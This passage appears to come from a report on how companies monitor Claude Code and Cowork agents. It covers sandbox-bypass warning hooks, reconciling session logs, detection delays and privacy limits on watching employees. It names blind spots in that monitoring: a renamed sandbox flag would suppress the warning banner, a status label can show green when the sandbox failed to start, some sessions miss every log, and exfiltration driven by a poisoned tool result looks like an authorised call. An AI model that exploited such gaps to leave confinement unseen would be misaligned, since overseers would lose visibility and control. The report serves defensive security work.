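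The other environment is Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Companies evaluating the product asked Anthropic why their endpoint security software could not monitor activity inside it. The isolation that confines Claude also blocks that software, which can detect only an opaque hypervisor process. Anthropic responded by letting administrators export event logs, which it concedes is "not the same as live monitoring".

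Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that the exporter runs inside the virtual machine and is subject to its network rules. If the company restricts outgoing traffic without allowing its own collector, the virtual machine drops the records without warning. Sessions already open do not pick up a new configuration. The company must set up this export separately from Claude Code's. A security team should therefore start a test session and confirm that its events arrive. Even then, the records come from the product being monitored, not from an independent sensor.

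### Apache Magpie's sandbox-bypass warning

Claude Code's records reach a security team after the event. Apache Magpie, the framework for handling vulnerability reports, also tries to make the developer notice at the moment of decision. It supplies a hook that works as follows:

1. Claude asks to run a shell command outside the sandbox by setting a flag named dangerouslyDisableSandbox in its tool call.
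2. Before the approval prompt appears, Claude Code runs the hook and passes it the tool call.
3. The hook searches the tool call for the flag. If the flag is set to true, the hook prints a red banner with the command and the reason Claude has given.
4. The developer then sees the usual prompt and decides.

The hook does not block anything. Its maintainers considered blocking, which needs only a different exit code, but rejected it because developers sometimes have a good reason to leave the sandbox. They expect that people who had to remove the hook each time would learn to stop using the protection. This is a sensible choice for a tool that developers install themselves, but the banner depends on a person reading it. A developer who sees it twenty times a day because of one awkward build will probably stop reading it, as people do with approval prompts.

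The hook also depends on the flag's name. If a new version of Claude Code renamed the flag, the hook would show no banner, just as when nothing leaves the sandbox. Magpie's instructions therefore include a short test to run after every upgrade. Commands on the exclusion list, such as gh in Magpie's own configuration, leave the sandbox without the flag, so they should not trigger the banner either.

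Magpie also adds a label to the bottom of the terminal window. The label is green for a sandboxed session, yellow if sandboxed commands run without a prompt, and red with the words "NO SANDBOX" if the sandbox is off. The script bases the label on settings files, so it would still show green if the settings enabled the sandbox but bubblewrap had failed to start.

Neither the banner nor the label is designed to send a record to the company, so the company needs telemetry or process events to count how often commands leave the sandbox.

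### Comparing the gateway with the launcher

Suppose a company requires Claude Code on its laptops to use both a launcher and a model gateway. In one week the gateway records 1,000 sessions and the launcher's log lists 870. The difference is 130 sessions, or 13% of the gateway's total.

Subtracting the totals can understate the gap, because some entries in the launcher's log may not correspond to a separate session at the gateway. A developer may have opened Claude Code and closed it without typing a prompt, and one background session can run the launcher twice. If 40 of the 870 entries are of this kind, only 830 match a gateway session, and 170 sessions (17%) have no matching entry. The company should therefore match individual entries to sessions by developer, laptop and time.

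Most of the unmatched sessions may have innocent causes. The table gives some likely ones.

| Cause | Did the launcher run? | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer cleared the conversation, which gives the same process a new session identifier | Yes | One process with several session identifiers |
| The launcher's log entry arrived late or got lost | Yes | A process event for the launcher |
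| Claude Code started the session in the background on Windows, where it ignores the launcher setting | No | The operating system named in the telemetry |
| The laptop has a version of Claude Code from before the setting existed | Not for background sessions | The version number in the telemetry |
| The background service has not restarted since the setting arrived | No | A warning from Claude Code's status command |
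| The developer opened Claude Code from a link in another application | Not for the first process | A process event that shows what started it |
| An automated job on a build server used the gateway | No, but the server may have its own limits | The account that made the request |

In the first two rows, the launcher ran and only the counts disagree. In most of the others, the agent may have had the developer's full authority even though nobody broke a rule. If 90 of the 130 sessions turn out to come from Windows laptops, the company needs to move that work into WSL 2 or a remote environment, and it has no reason to question the developers.

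Neither log would record sessions that use a personal account and go directly to the provider, use another vendor's agent, or run on a computer the company does not manage. These sessions are missing from both the 1,000 and the 870, so the 13% is not an estimate of how much of the company's agent use is unconfined. Process events and network logs can reveal some of these sessions on company laptops. For an unmanaged computer, the company has only the audit logs of the services the agent used.

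### When detection is too late

Claude Code records a tool's result when the tool finishes, so if a command deletes a database, that record does not exist until the database is gone. The record then has to reach the collector and match an alert rule, and someone has to be awake to see the alert. Anthropic leaves alerting to the company using Claude Code, so this delay depends on how well that company has built its systems.

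Detection still helps when the harm continues over time. If an attacker has copied a token that lasts 90 days, an alert within the hour lets the company revoke it and prevent almost all the misuse. But the company can't take back source code that the attacker has already downloaded, and it can restore a deleted repository only if somebody has a backup. To prevent such actions, it needs a control that blocks the request, such as branch protection or a token without permission to delete.

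Some attacks may not produce an alert. Anthropic observes that once a poisoned tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised API call. The company therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though inspection adds delay and misses some attacks.

With Apple's framework, a security tool can either hold a program for approval or only record that it started. Holding every program delays each launch, and a wrong rule stops legitimate work. A company could begin by only recording launches, use the results to correct its rules, and then block the launches it is sure should be blocked.

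### Alerts from ordinary work

Many alerts will come from developers whose tools don't work in the sandbox. If thirty developers each leave it once to run the same build command, the sandbox probably blocks something the build needs, and the company should add a narrow exception. Somebody should ask why when a single developer leaves it thirty times in a week, each time for a different command. Developers who can't get their work done tend to work around rules, so these alerts are also an early warning that a control is losing support.

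Magpie has a second hook that helps with the diagnosis. After each shell command, it searches the output for errors that the sandbox is known to cause, such as a refused connection to Docker or a temporary file that a program could not create. It recognises seven groups of errors and points the developer to an explanation of each. It misses failures that a build tool reports only as "build error", so a lack of hints doesn't prove that the sandbox is causing no problems.

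A company can look for the same patterns centrally by counting how often each project and command leads to a request to leave the sandbox. If the count falls after a new exception is added, that would suggest the exception solved the problem. It could also mean that developers switched to another agent, and the company can check process events to see whether they did.

### Limits on watching developers

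Records of what agents do also contain information about the employees who use them. By default, Claude Code's telemetry includes the length of each prompt but not its text, Claude's replies or the arguments of tool calls. It also includes active time, part of which is time the developer spends typing and reading. A security team doesn't need that figure to find unconfined agents, and a manager could misuse it to judge how hard someone works.

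The option that logs requests to run commands outside the sandbox, the most useful security record, also logs the full text of every command, along with file paths and web addresses. Anthropic warns that these can contain sensitive values. A company can configure its collector to keep the sandbox field and discard the rest before storing the data. Such filters need testing. For example, if a company logs prompt text, the text appears in events under two different names, so a filter that removes only one leaves it in place. Turning on prompt logging also turns on logging of Claude's replies unless an administrator sets that option separately.

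Cowork's events always include the user's email address, and Anthropic suggests removing it at the collector if this is a concern. A company that does so may not know whom to ask about an unexplained session. Replacing the address with a code that only a few investigators can look up would hide it from most people while still letting those investigators identify the user.

The law on monitoring at work differs between countries. In the European Union, data protection law requires an employer to state a purpose and collect only the data needed for it, and in some member states the employer must also consult or reach agreement with employee representatives. If the purpose is to find agents that run without a sandbox, process starts, settings reports and session counts are largely enough. Storing every developer's conversations with an agent would be much harder to justify for that purpose.
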